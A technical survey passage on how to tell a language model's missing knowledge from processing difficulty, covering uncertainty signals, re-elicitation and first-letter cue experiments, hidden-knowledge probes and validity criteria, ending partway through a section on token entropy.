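# Telling a language model's ignorance from the difficulty of the task

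## Ignorance, difficulty and uncertainty

A large language model is a neural network trained on an enormous collection of text to predict what comes next. During training, it stores some facts in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Researchers call these stored facts parametric knowledge. A closed-book question is one the model has to answer from this knowledge alone, without documents or a web search. If the model answers incorrectly, it may lack the fact, or it may have everything it needs and still fail at the task. Most measures of a model's uncertainty rise in both cases, so it takes some care to tell them apart.

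Suppose someone asks a language model for the birth year of a minor nineteenth-century painter who appears in a single exhibition catalogue. The model can't work out the year from the painter's name, so it can answer reliably only if it learned the year in training. Now suppose the question is 473,816 × 29,154. The times tables and the method of long multiplication appear many times in the training data, so the model isn't missing any facts. But the calculation takes thirty single-digit products, plus carrying and adding, and one mistake makes the answer wrong.

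In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts gave dates in July, June and January, but the real date is in autumn. They call a birthday an arbitrary fact because no pattern links people to birthdays, so a model can only memorise them. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, they expect a model tested straight after that training to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

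*Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) defines the arithmetic load of a multiplication as the total number of digits times the number of non-zero digits. The load is 16 for 47 × 36 and 121 for the long multiplication above. Across models from the Gemini, Qwen, OpenAI and xAI families, accuracy fell steeply as the load grew and was often close to zero above 100, although the same models read the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time. Small models fail at much lower loads. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested Gemma-4-E2B without written working, and it got 40% of two-digit by two-digit products right and 0.8% of three-digit by four-digit ones. Access to tools also matters. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested seven model set-ups on plain addition, and accuracy dropped as the numbers got longer for all of them except Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution.

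### Known or unknown, easy or hard

*Ignorance* here means that a model's trained weights do not hold a fact the question requires. It is always relative to a particular model, the *focal model*, whose knowledge somebody wants to measure. *Processing demand* is how much reasoning or calculation a question needs once the solver has all the facts. It is close to zero for the painter's birth year and high for the multiplication. *Population difficulty* is the share of a reference group of solvers, human or model, that gets the question wrong. *Uncertainty* is how far a model's output leaves the answer open. Most of the available methods actually measure uncertainty.

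Ignorance and processing demand can vary separately, which gives four combinations.

| | Little processing | Much processing |
|---|---|---|
| **The model holds the facts** | What is the capital of France? | What is 473,816 × 29,154? |
| **The model lacks a fact** | In what year was the obscure painter born? | On what day of the week was the obscure painter born? |

The weekday question requires a calendar calculation that the model may or may not be able to do and a date that it doesn't have. Ordinary benchmarks contain such questions. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) gives the example "Who is the father of the father of Anwer Ali?", which Gemini 2.5 Pro answered incorrectly both directly and step by step.

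The top right cell covers more than arithmetic. *Composition Collapse* (2026) first checked that models held each fact, then asked questions that combined them. Of 251 apparent failures that the researchers reviewed, 181 were real failures to combine those facts, often because the model confused the order of events. The other 70 came from formatting or scoring problems.

Accuracy alone does not show whether a model lacks knowledge or makes mistakes in processing. If two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, one may lack forty facts while the other knows every fact but makes mistakes in forty calculations. A correct answer may also be luck, since a blind guess on a four-option question succeeds a quarter of the time. *Beyond Accuracy* (Patil, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) likewise criticizes algebra benchmarks for combining many sorts of difficulty in one score, and varies one sort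 at a time instead. In one series, the models had to add up products of single digits, such as 3×2 + 6×5. All seven models scored 100% with up to twelve products and collapsed somewhere between twenty and thirty. The longer sums require no new facts, so the drop must come from processing. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) stresses that accuracy also does not separate facts a model never stored from facts it stored but fails to recall.

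### What each failure calls for

A fact the model doesn't know has to come from outside the model. A system can search documents and give the model the relevant passage, or the model can say that it doesn't know. A hard problem calls for more reasoning, a calculator or a stronger model, although a stronger model usually knows more facts too, so it may also supply a missing fact. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) similarly matches remedies to causes, including a clarifying question for an ambiguous request. The models in the study tended to classify requests as ambiguous and seldom as beyond their own ability.

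*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) examines how much reasoning helps when a model already has the knowledge it needs. Models received a dictionary with a number for each word, were told which words to look up, and had only to keep a running total. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently, it completes *t* steps without error with probability *p*^*t*, and its success rate falls to *s* after about ln *s* / ln *p* steps. At 99% accuracy per step, a model has even odds of completing about 69 steps, and at 99.9%, about 693. The real models did worse than the formula suggests, because their error rate rose as earlier mistakes accumulated in the conversation. Qwen3-32B, answering without written reasoning, fell below 50% within fifteen turns of one look-up each. Reasoning greatly increased the number of steps models could complete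 in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could not manage four, while R1, the reasoning version, managed over 100 and GPT-5 over 2,100.

Longer thinking helps much less when the model is missing a fact. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 reasoning models on closed-book questions at several levels of effort. For most of the models, thinking longer did not consistently improve accuracy, and it sometimes led to more wrong answers. When gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, thought longer about the short factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark, 95% of its new errors were on questions it had declined to answer at lower effort. Zhao, Hooi and Ng argue on theoretical grounds that more computation by a fixed model only reworks what the model already contains, so it cannot add information about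 an arbitrary fact.

In *Thinking to Recall*, however, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) switched reasoning on and off in Gemini 2.5 models and Qwen3-32B, and found that it helped even with single-step factual questions. Questions that the benchmark marked as complex showed no larger gain than simple ones. Reasoning seems to help partly because writing down related facts makes the wanted fact easier to recall. Part of the effect doesn't depend on content, since replacing the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with repeated "Let me think." still raised its accuracy on one question set from 20.6%, with reasoning off, to 26.2%. These results are compatible with those of Zhao and colleagues, who compared more thinking with less and allow that some may be better than none. A question that a model answers correctly only with reasoning is therefore not necessarily hard to process, because the fact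 may have been in the weights but difficult to recall.

### Uncertainty, confidence and calibration

A language model normally picks each next word at random, according to the probabilities it assigns to the candidates, so the same question can get different answers. Repeated sampling means asking the question several times and looking at how much the answers vary. Calderon and colleagues, for instance, took eight answers to every question. A *signal* is a single number computed from a model's answers or internal activity, such as the amount of disagreement among the samples. A *composite score* combines several signals into one number or verdict.

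Kalai and colleagues give two examples in which a model's samples disagree for different reasons. The three birthdays differed because the model lacked a fact. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, though the correct answer is 1. No fact was missing this time, because the word was in the question. Someone who saw only the disagreement could not have told which case involved a missing fact.

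*Confidence* is the degree of certainty in a particular answer. One can estimate it from the probabilities of the words, from how often sampled answers agree, or by asking the model for a number between 0 and 100. Confidence is *calibrated* if it matches success rates, so that about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. Calibration is useful, but it doesn't distinguish between the reasons an answer might be wrong. A perfectly calibrated model would give the same 30% confidence to a birthday it half remembers and a multiplication it gets wrong seven times out of ten.

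One also cannot rely on the model to indicate when it does not know. Most benchmarks give no credit for *expressed uncertainty*, a statement in the answer that the model does not know or is unsure. When a correct answer gets one point and a wrong answer or an "I don't know" gets none, guessing never lowers the score, and Kalai and colleagues argue that optimising models for such tests keeps them guessing.

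The usual ways of dividing up uncertainty do not draw the needed line either. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) separates questions that have no single answer from questions that have one but exceed the model's capabilities, and calls the second case model uncertainty. The painter and the multiplication both fall under it. (The formal division of uncertainty into components is a larger subject, and it has the same difficulty to face.)

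Researchers mostly compare signals by their *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a model lacks the fact it needs for two questions, which get ignorance scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and knows it for three others, which get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a question from the first group with one from the second, and the question from the first group scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), three Gemma 3 models stated their confidence in their answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. As a signal of which answers were right, that confidence had AUROCs of 0.498, 0.505 and 0.565 for the models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters,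 so for the two smaller models it was about as good as guessing.

Interpreting a score requires checking what counts as the positive case. In the toy example, it was a missing fact. In the Gemma figures, it was whether the answer was right, which, like accuracy, doesn't separate ignorance from difficulty. A signal could reach 0.9 at predicting errors purely by detecting long calculations.

### Difficulty is relative to a group

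Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, estimate population difficulty directly, as the fraction of a set of reference models that answer wrongly. A problem that six out of eight models miss has a difficulty of 0.75. They point out that this number depends on which models are in the set. A focal model may also do better or worse on a problem than the group does. Qwen3-8B solved one competition problem with a difficulty of 0.75, although it solved only two of seven other versions of it. The painter's birth year would have a population difficulty close to 1 with almost any reference group, but a curator who wrote the catalogue would find it trivial.

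People and models are quite different groups. The usual measure of how well they agree on which questions are harder is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings and ignores how far apart the items are. It runs from −1 for opposite orders, through 0 for no relation, to 1 for the same order. If people rank four questions 1, 2, 3, 4 from easiest to hardest and models rank them 2, 1, 3, 4, the squared differences in rank add up to 2, and the correlation is 1 − 6·2/(4·15) = 0.8.

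The figures from real exams are far lower. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) treated 21 models as a class of students, estimated from their answers how hard each item was for them, and compared the result with the item's difficulty for real students in field tests. The rank correlation was 0.13 on the United States Medical Licensing Examination, about 0.3 on Cambridge English reading questions and on the SAT's reading and writing section, and 0.39 on SAT mathematics. Of the third of medical items that students found hardest, 70.4% were solved by more than 90% of the models. Li, Chen and colleagues call this the Curse of Knowledge. Some of the gap is a ceiling effect, which I think is unavoidable. Nearly every model solves three quarters of the medical items, so those items differ too little in difficulty for the models to produce a strong correlation.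 Bao and colleagues, using eight models and harder material, found correlations of 0.35 and 0.54 on two sets of competition mathematics problems.

So a human label of "hard" is weak evidence about what a model will find hard, and even weaker evidence about what it doesn't know. Models' own difficulty ratings are not much better. Li and colleagues also had each model rate the difficulty of the items, and those ratings predicted the model's errors with an average AUROC of 0.56.

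### When a score measures the wrong thing

Psychologists faced this kind of problem with tests that were meant to measure one trait but mostly measured another. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, asked for two kinds of evidence. *Convergent validity* means that independent methods of measuring the same thing agree. *Discriminant validity* means that a measure does not mainly track something other than its target. A test can fail to show discriminant validity by correlating too highly with tests it should differ from.

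A social intelligence test from the 1930s is a classic example of a failed test. Its memory, comprehension and vocabulary subtests correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, but they correlated with the matching subtests of an ordinary mental alertness test at 0.31, 0.48 and 0.47 respectively. The test therefore gave no grounds for treating social intelligence as a separate ability.

Campbell and Fiske also warn that two measures may agree only because they share a method. In one of their examples, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates for courtesy and for honesty correlated at 0.74, while the courtesy ratings and a word-association test for courtesy correlated at 0.13. The raters' general impression of each classmate presumably explains much of the higher correlation. Two signals computed from the same eight sampled answers may agree for a similar reason, so their agreement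 is poor evidence that either one measures ignorance.

A language model's ignorance score should agree with some independent way of establishing that the fact is missing, and should agree with it better than with population difficulty or processing demand. Requiring no correlation with difficulty would be too strict, because obscure facts are missing from many models at once, which makes ignorance and population difficulty correlate. Campbell and Fiske thought that evidence of relative validity was perhaps all one could hope for in practice. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the same two criteria to benchmarks of model ability.

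In social science, a neighbouring field, researchers who use a language model as a measuring instrument rarely check any aspect of validity other than convergent validity. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) reviewed 50 such tasks and found that researchers had checked convergent validity in 38 and reported no validation in eight.

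## Absent, unreachable and misapplied knowledge

An independent check on an ignorance score requires questions about facts the model is already known to lack. Researchers cannot look this up directly in the weights, so they infer it from the model's behavior. A model that answers wrongly may never have stored the fact, may have stored it but failed to recall it, or may produce it in most contexts but not in this one. Several procedures help to distinguish these cases. They can give good evidence that a model holds a fact, but none can prove that a fact is absent.

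### Counting correct samples

The simplest procedure is to ask the model the same question many times and count the correct answers. Zorik Gekhman and colleagues did this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), sorting facts into known, weakly known and unknown. They counted a fact as unknown if none of the model's sampled answers was correct.

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, used a similar procedure for vocabulary. They gave six open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families a definition and asked for the word it defined. Each model answered once with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next word, and 20 more times with random sampling. A word counted as known if at least six of the 20 samples were acceptable, and as a failure only if the model missed it in all 21 attempts.

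A model that can produce a fact, but rarely does, may give no correct answers in 20 samples. If it answers correctly with probability *p* on each try, independently, it misses all 20 times with probability (1 − *p*)^20, which is 12% when *p* is 10%. At the usual 95% level, zero correct answers in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 misses in a row.

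Xia and colleagues gave the models another 20 tries at the words they had failed, changing only the random seed. The models then produced 11.2% of the English words and 4.5% of the Chinese words. When the researchers made the two smallest models sample less randomly, the share of English words that counted as failures rose by about four percentage points, because improbable answers came up even less often.

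Counting correct answers can also overstate a model's knowledge, because some may be guesses. In *KScope*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) try to separate guessing from knowledge by looking at the whole distribution of answers. They take 100 answers to a three-option question, spread over 20 paraphrases, and use a series of statistical tests to sort the model's knowledge into five classes. If most of the answers are invalid (refusals, for example), or if the valid ones don't differ detectably from an even split, they classify the knowledge as absent. Otherwise, further tests identify the options the model favours. One favourite means consistent knowledge and two mean conflicting knowledge, and each is either correct or wrong, depending on whether the favourites include the right option.

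For example, a split of 36%, 33% and 31% would count as absent knowledge, one of 48%, 44% and 8% as conflicting, and one of 80%, 12% and 8% as consistent. Entropy, a common measure of spread, can miss such differences. A split of 45%, 45% and 10% has two leading options and one of 60%, 20% and 20% has only one, but both have an entropy of about 1.37 bits. Xiao and colleagues applied the tests to nine models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 70 billion parameters. The models' knowledge was consistent, whether right or wrong, more often than it was conflicting. When it was conflicting, the right option was usually one of the leading ones.

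The absent class is not the same as ignorance. A model whose training data lacked the painter's birth year may favour one option because it looks typical for the period, and the tests would then classify its knowledge as consistent but wrong. The absent class can also include facts that the model holds, because the tests assign it whenever they fail to find a difference from an even split, and small samples make differences harder to find. Some consistent wrong answers may be processing errors, because the models reasoned in writing before they answered and one of the four question sets requires them to combine several facts.

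### Asking again in other words

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) make the most direct attempt to separate facts a model lacks from facts it has but can't reach. They took closed-book questions that a model got wrong from two benchmarks, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, and asked each one again in 30 paraphrases, with three different instructions to answer briefly and five decoding settings, which control how randomly the model picks its words. None of these changes gives the model new information.

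Kim and colleagues' re-elicitation test sorts the original mistakes into three classes. If any combination produces the right answer, the mistake is a *recoverable error*. If none does, the mistake is a *persistent error* when the model commits to an answer every time. When the model says at least once that it doesn't know or isn't sure, the question goes into a separate class for expressed uncertainty.

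They call a recoverable error a semantic illusion, after an experiment in which people say that Moses took two animals of each kind on the ark, although they know that it was Noah. They call a persistent error a confabulation, which is confusing because the literature on semantic entropy uses that word for a wrong answer that changes arbitrarily from one sample to the next. Semantic entropy is the spread of a model's sampled answers after answers with the same meaning are grouped. A persistent error may vary between samples, but it may also be the same wrong answer every time, in which case semantic entropy would be zero.

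About ten paraphrases were enough to make the labels stable. Kim and colleagues compared labels from smaller sets of paraphrases with the labels from all 30, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of labels agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they agree completely. With ten paraphrases, kappa reached about 0.8. Across conditions, Llama 3.1 8B gave identical responses only 34% of the time, but the labels agreed 85% of the time. Kim and colleagues also checked whether the paraphrases gave the answer away, and found that, on average, rewording a question left the probability of the correct answer almost unchanged for both recoverable and persistent errors.

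Models often recall recoverable facts under only a few wordings of the question. In the median case, Gemma 3 12B gave the right answer for 17% of the wordings and Llama 3.1 8B for 13%, or about five and four wordings out of 30. A researcher who tried two or three rewordings would miss many of these facts.

Stable labels show that more paraphrases of the same sort would change little, but not that the remaining facts are missing. The models were always told to give only an answer, so they couldn't reason in writing first. In the *Thinking to Recall* experiments, reasoning helped models recall even single-step facts. A fact that a model can recall only by reasoning therefore still counts as a persistent error, so Kim and colleagues treat the rate of persistent errors as an upper bound on the knowledge that a model can't reach. A new wording can lower this rate by turning a persistent error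 into a recoverable one, but it can't raise the rate, because it can't undo a correct answer that the model has already given.

The researchers labelled the same wrong answers a second time after adding a fourth instruction, which told the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. With ten paraphrases, the errors divided as follows.

| Instructions | Persistent | Recoverable | Expressed uncertainty |
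|---|---|---|---|
| Three that ask only for an answer | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| The same three, plus one that allows "I don't know" | 4% | 64% | 32% |

One extra instruction left almost no questions in the persistent class, although the models' weights hadn't changed, so the 4% can't be an upper bound on ignorance. For most of the questions that left the class, no wording produced the right answer, and these are the questions where one would expect to find missing facts. The combined share of persistent errors and expressed uncertainty is much more stable, at 38% without the extra instruction and 36% with it.

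Researchers often don't check whether a model's errors go away under a different wording, instruction or decoding setting. Kim and colleagues reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. In their main analysis, 15% of the papers concluded that fixing the errors takes outside knowledge or retraining, and most of those (11% of all the papers) had never done this check.

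### Which signals respond to which errors

Kim and colleagues used these labels to re-evaluate 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, using Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They gave the methods only the original question, not the paraphrases or labels. Seven of the methods rely on an estimate of the model's uncertainty, and their average results were as follows.

| | Persistent | Recoverable | Expressed uncertainty |
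|---|---|---|---|
| Errors missed, answer-only instructions | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Errors missed, "I don't know" allowed | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |
| Detected errors corrected, answer-only instructions | 3.9% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Detected errors corrected, "I don't know" allowed | 2.2% | 30.4% | 0.4% |

With answer-only instructions, the uncertainty-based methods missed about a third of persistent errors and about a third of recoverable ones. The small difference between the two rates is not meaningful, because results varied across methods with standard deviations of about 25 percentage points. Across all 14 methods, detection was slightly worse for persistent errors than for recoverable ones.

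The gap appears once the model is allowed to say that it doesn't know. The methods then missed 50.4% of the persistent errors, but these are only the 4% of errors where the model keeps committing to a wrong answer even though it could decline to give one. Uncertainty is, unsurprisingly, a poor guide to such errors. Because the group is so small and unusual, the 50.4% figure is weak evidence about missing facts in general.

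In both conditions, the methods were best at finding expressed uncertainty. A detector evaluated on all wrong answers together can therefore score misleadingly well by picking out those in which the model has already said that it doesn't know.

Kim and colleagues also compared three types of signal. Verbal signals, which use the doubt a model puts into words, were the best at finding expressed uncertainty and the worst at finding persistent errors, since a confident wrong answer contains no doubt. Latent signals, which come from the model's internal activity, were the best at finding persistent errors, and found them more often than recoverable ones. Consistency signals, which compare several sampled answers, had an advantage in correcting recoverable errors, but this result does not show that they were better at detecting them.

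These comparisons use two verbal methods, four latent ones and three based on consistency, and two methods belong to more than one group. The comparisons support including internal signals in an ignorance score, but they don't show that those signals detect ignorance itself, because persistent errors involve both absent and unreachable facts.

Methods that supply outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the persistent errors they detected, while methods that intervene during or after generation without new knowledge corrected almost none. Even the outside-knowledge methods did better on recoverable errors. Kim and colleagues suggest that correction depends on whether the added text contains the missing fact. They also found that these methods detect all three classes at similar rates, so they sometimes retrieve facts the model could already have produced.

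### The first letter of a missing word

People with a word on the tip of their tongue can't say it, but they would recognise it and can often guess its first letter. Xia and colleagues tested whether language models have anything comparable. Their data set has 1,503 English and 903 Chinese words with definitions. The models failed all 21 attempts on 15–29% of the English words and 57–72% of the Chinese ones.

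The researchers first gave the models a multiple-choice test on the words they had failed, showing the same four options in four different orders. A model counted as recognising a word if it picked it in at least three of the orders, and as not recognising it if it picked it in at most one. Recognised words outnumbered unrecognised ones by 11.2 to 1 in English and 4.9 to 1 in Chinese. But a model can pass this test by working out which option best fits the definition. When the researchers replaced the right word with a plausible wrong one, the models consistently chose the wrong one for 28–41% of the items. Recognition alone is therefore weak evidence that the word was available to the model.

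The main experiment avoids this problem by giving no options. After a failure, the researchers told the model the first letter of the English word, or the first character of the Chinese one, and took 20 new samples. They compared this with 20 new samples without the hint. A word counted as recovered if any sample was right.

| | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| New attempt, no hint | 11.2% | 4.5% |
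| Correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

In one case, Qwen2.5-72B had to name the belief that countries should manage their international relations without input from others. It answered "isolationism" 21 times. When the prompt added that the word begins with *u*, it answered "unilateralism" in 20 out of 20 samples. It never gave that answer when it tried again without the letter or with a wrong letter.

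The correct letter also helped when only one word fit the definition, so its benefit does not seem to come simply from narrowing down several equally good answers. Three annotators checked every failed English word, and a majority agreed that the definition picked out a single word in 330 of 640 cases. The correct letter raised success on those words by 50.5 points, about the same as on the whole set.

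Failing the recognition test didn't show that a word was missing either. When given the correct letter, the models named 49.1% of the English words they had neither named nor recognised before, compared with 62.8% of the words they had recognised. Asking the models to think step by step, with no letter, raised success by 31 points on English words and about six points on Chinese words, compared with a plain retry with the same number of samples.

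The re-elicitation test doesn't allow hints such as a first letter, so a word that the model produces only when given its first letter would count as a persistent error. If other kinds of facts behave like English words, many persistent errors involve knowledge that the model has but can't reach.

There are two accounts of what the letter does. On the retrieval account, the model has already stored the link from the definition to the word, and the letter makes that link strong enough to produce the word. On the constrained-search account, the model searches the words it has learned that begin with *u* and picks the one that best fits the definition. Most of the results are consistent with both accounts. The models almost never produced invented words when given their first letters, but a search through real words would not find those either. Both accounts also predict that the models will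 do worse when given a wrong letter.

One comparison by Xia and colleagues favours retrieval. Instead of the first letters of the correct answer, they gave the models the first letters of another real word that seemed to fit the definition equally well. In English, the models produced the correct word in 61.8% of cases and the alternative in 32.9%. A search based on fit alone should produce the two at similar rates. However, the comparison covers only 44 definitions, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 8 to 48 percentage points, and there was no clear difference in Chinese. The correct word might also have an advantage because it is more common or appears more often alongside the words in the definition.

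For labeling ignorance, the choice between the accounts matters less than it might seem, at least with vocabulary. To pick "unilateralism" from the words beginning with *u*, a model has to know roughly what it means, so some of the knowledge is in the weights under either account. With other facts, a hint can make the answer much easier to guess. If the hint is that the painter's birth year begins with 186, only ten years are possible, and 20 independent random guesses would include the right one 88% of the time. A correct answer in 20 attempts would then show very little about what the model knew.

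Xia and colleagues also tried the test on 300 facts that aren't about vocabulary, and it recovered almost nothing. Among the items that four models recognised but couldn't produce, the correct cue recovered 2.0% (6 of 303) and a wrong cue 1.3%. The result mainly shows that the cue test is specific to words, which is how the researchers read it. It doesn't show that the models lack the other 98% of the items, because the set included 90 products of two-digit numbers along with 120 capital cities and 90 chemical elements. A product has to be calculated, so there is no stored word for a cue to recover. Each model failed on about 100 of the 300 items, and since capitals and elements are very common facts, the products may account for many of the failures.

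They also looked for signals that separate recognised from unrecognised failures. The spread of a model's sampled answers predicted naming failures with AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.81, but it separated the two types of failure with AUROCs of only 0.46 to 0.66. Hidden-state probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, were no better at separating the two types, and they predicted naming failures less well than the failures of other models did. When the models could report that a word was on the tip of their tongue, they did so about equally often for both types. The English groups of unrecognised words had only 18 to 41 items per model, so the tests could have missed a modest effect. Still, these signals seem much better at predicting that an answer will fail than at showing why.

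### Answers that a model ranks first but never gives

A model may also hold information about a fact that it doesn't produce even in a very large number of samples. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures knowledge by ranking. For each question, it scores a set of correct and incorrect answers and calculates the fraction of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. This fraction is like an AUROC for a single question.

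The score can be external, using only the probabilities the model assigns to its output, or internal, using its hidden states. If an internal score ranks answers better than every external one, the model has *hidden knowledge*. Here the internal score came from a linear probe trained on other questions to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The training and test questions shared no people, companies or works, so the probe could not have learned the test facts during training.

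One example is the question of which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine called the B58. The researchers scored six candidate answers from Gemma 2 9B, two correct and four incorrect, which gave eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of generating them got three pairs right, because the model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. Asking the model whether each answer was true got five right. The probe got all eight right, although the model never generated "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples.

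The full study used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. On average across Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the probe measured 40% more knowledge than the best external score. The gap was 14% for Llama and 57% for Gemma. In a smaller test with Qwen3-32B, it was 12.5%.

In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. By the formula above, that limits the true success rate to about 0.3%, compared with 14% for 20 samples. Yet for 7.2% of all questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though no sample was correct and the model gave the right answer a probability below 1%. That is roughly one in eight of the questions that a researcher counting correct answers in 1,000 samples would have labelled unknown.

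Gekhman and colleagues describe these as cases in which the model knows the answer perfectly and practically never says it. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a ranking. A model with only a vague idea of an author's nationality and period could use it to rank a suitable name above unsuitable ones. The right answer is also the only candidate in these cases that wasn't sampled from the model, so it may differ from the others in ways unrelated to truth. However, a better probe might well find more hidden knowledge. The study gives good evidence that the model has some information about the answer in many cases where it appears ignorant, but it is less clear how often that information amounts to knowing the fact.

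### Confident errors on known facts

A model can also know a fact, normally produce it, and still get it wrong with high confidence. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such cases in models from the Mistral, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 families. They first selected questions that a model answered correctly six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with random sampling. Then they asked the same questions after some irrelevant text. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students, Alice and Bob, are taking a difficult test, and the text contains deliberate spelling mistakes. If the model now answered wrongly, the cause was unlikely to be a missing fact.

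The researchers measured confidence in three ways: the probability of the first word of the answer, the gap between the two most probable first words, and semantic entropy. For each measure they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, but between 10% and 40% of the errors were still on the confident side. Training a model to follow instructions seems to make this worse. After the text about the child, about 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a probability above 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors were above 0.9. Gemma 2 27B was no better than the 9B model.

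The two versions of the irrelevant text produce confident errors on the same questions more often than chance would, so these errors aren't just noise. For the instruction-tuned Mistral model on TriviaQA, 36% of the questions with a confident error in either version had one in both, compared with about 8% for random sets of errors of the same size.

Some of the errors may involve facts that the models only half knew, since five correct random samples in a row are compatible, at the 95% level, with a success rate as low as 55%. But most are probably errors of application. They are recoverable under the re-elicitation test because the models answer the plain question correctly. A good ignorance score should stay low on these errors, but a researcher who counts every wrong answer as a sign of ignorance would rate the score as worse for it.

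### Which labels are upper bounds

Labels based on failure generally give an upper bound on ignorance. The main examples are labels that require zero correct samples and labels that count persistent errors together with expressed uncertainty. A model that lacks a fact and can't guess it will fail every attempt, so these labels include all such cases. They also include facts the model could have recalled with a one-letter hint, some reasoning or a different wording. More varied attempts can only remove questions from the set, which tightens the bound.

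The condition about guessing matters because Kim and colleagues count an error as recoverable after a single correct answer, and their full set of paraphrases, instructions and decoding settings has 450 combinations. A model that knows only which century the painter was born in has about a 1% chance of guessing the year. Ten independent guesses would give it about a 10% chance of being right at least once, and 450 would give it about a 99% chance. A model's answers to similar prompts are far from independent, so the real risk is smaller. But with enough attempts, lucky guesses can move truly missing facts into the recoverable class, and then the label is no longer an upper bound. Researchers can guard against this by choosing questions with many plausible answers and requiring more correct answers than guessing would produce.

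The bound is also useful only for questions that need little processing, because a model that fails every attempt at a long multiplication would count as ignorant under any of these labels.

Other labels miss some cases of absent knowledge, so they are not upper bounds on it. Xiao and colleagues' absent class leaves out models that lack the fact but favour one wrong answer. Counting only persistent errors leaves out models that answer "I don't know". Removing every question on which a probe ranks the right answer first would leave a smaller set, but it might also remove questions on which the model has only partial information.

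If a third of the questions labelled unknown are about facts the model has learned but can't retrieve, a perfect ignorance score would give those questions low values, which would lower its AUROC. A score that simply predicts failure would do better on the same test. To tell the two kinds of score apart, a researcher would need some control over which facts the model had learned.

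## The signals that scores are built from

An ignorance score must use numbers that can be computed without knowing the right answer. These can come from the model's probabilities for a single answer, a comparison of several answers, the words the model uses, or its internal activity. They differ in how much computation they need and in how they fail, but most rise with difficulty as well as with ignorance.

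### Token entropy

Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability *p*, and the entropy of these probabilities is *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*. The entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and 1 bit when two tokens have half each. Mean token entropy is the average of *H* over the tokens in an answer. It takes almost no extra computation, because the model calculates the probabilities anyway, but some services don't give users access to them.

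Averaging entropy over all tokens can hide uncertainty at the one token that matters. If a model gives two numbers equal probability at one token in a 400-token solution and is certain of every other token, the mean entropy is 1/400 of a bit. If it writes only the number, the mean is 1 bit. Entropy also rises when a model splits its probability between two wordings of the same answer, even though the answer itself isn't in doubt.

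*When an LLM Is Apprehensive About Its Answers* (Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues, 2025) avoided both problems by using multiple-choice questions. The models answered about 12,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by giving only the option's number, so the entropy was computed from one or two tokens. A larger model rated how much reasoning each question required. These are some of the AUROCs for predicting errors from entropy.

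| | Phi-4 | Mistral Small 24B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| History | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Law | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Physics | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Mathematics | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| All subjects, little reasoning | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| All subjects, much reasoning | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.73 |

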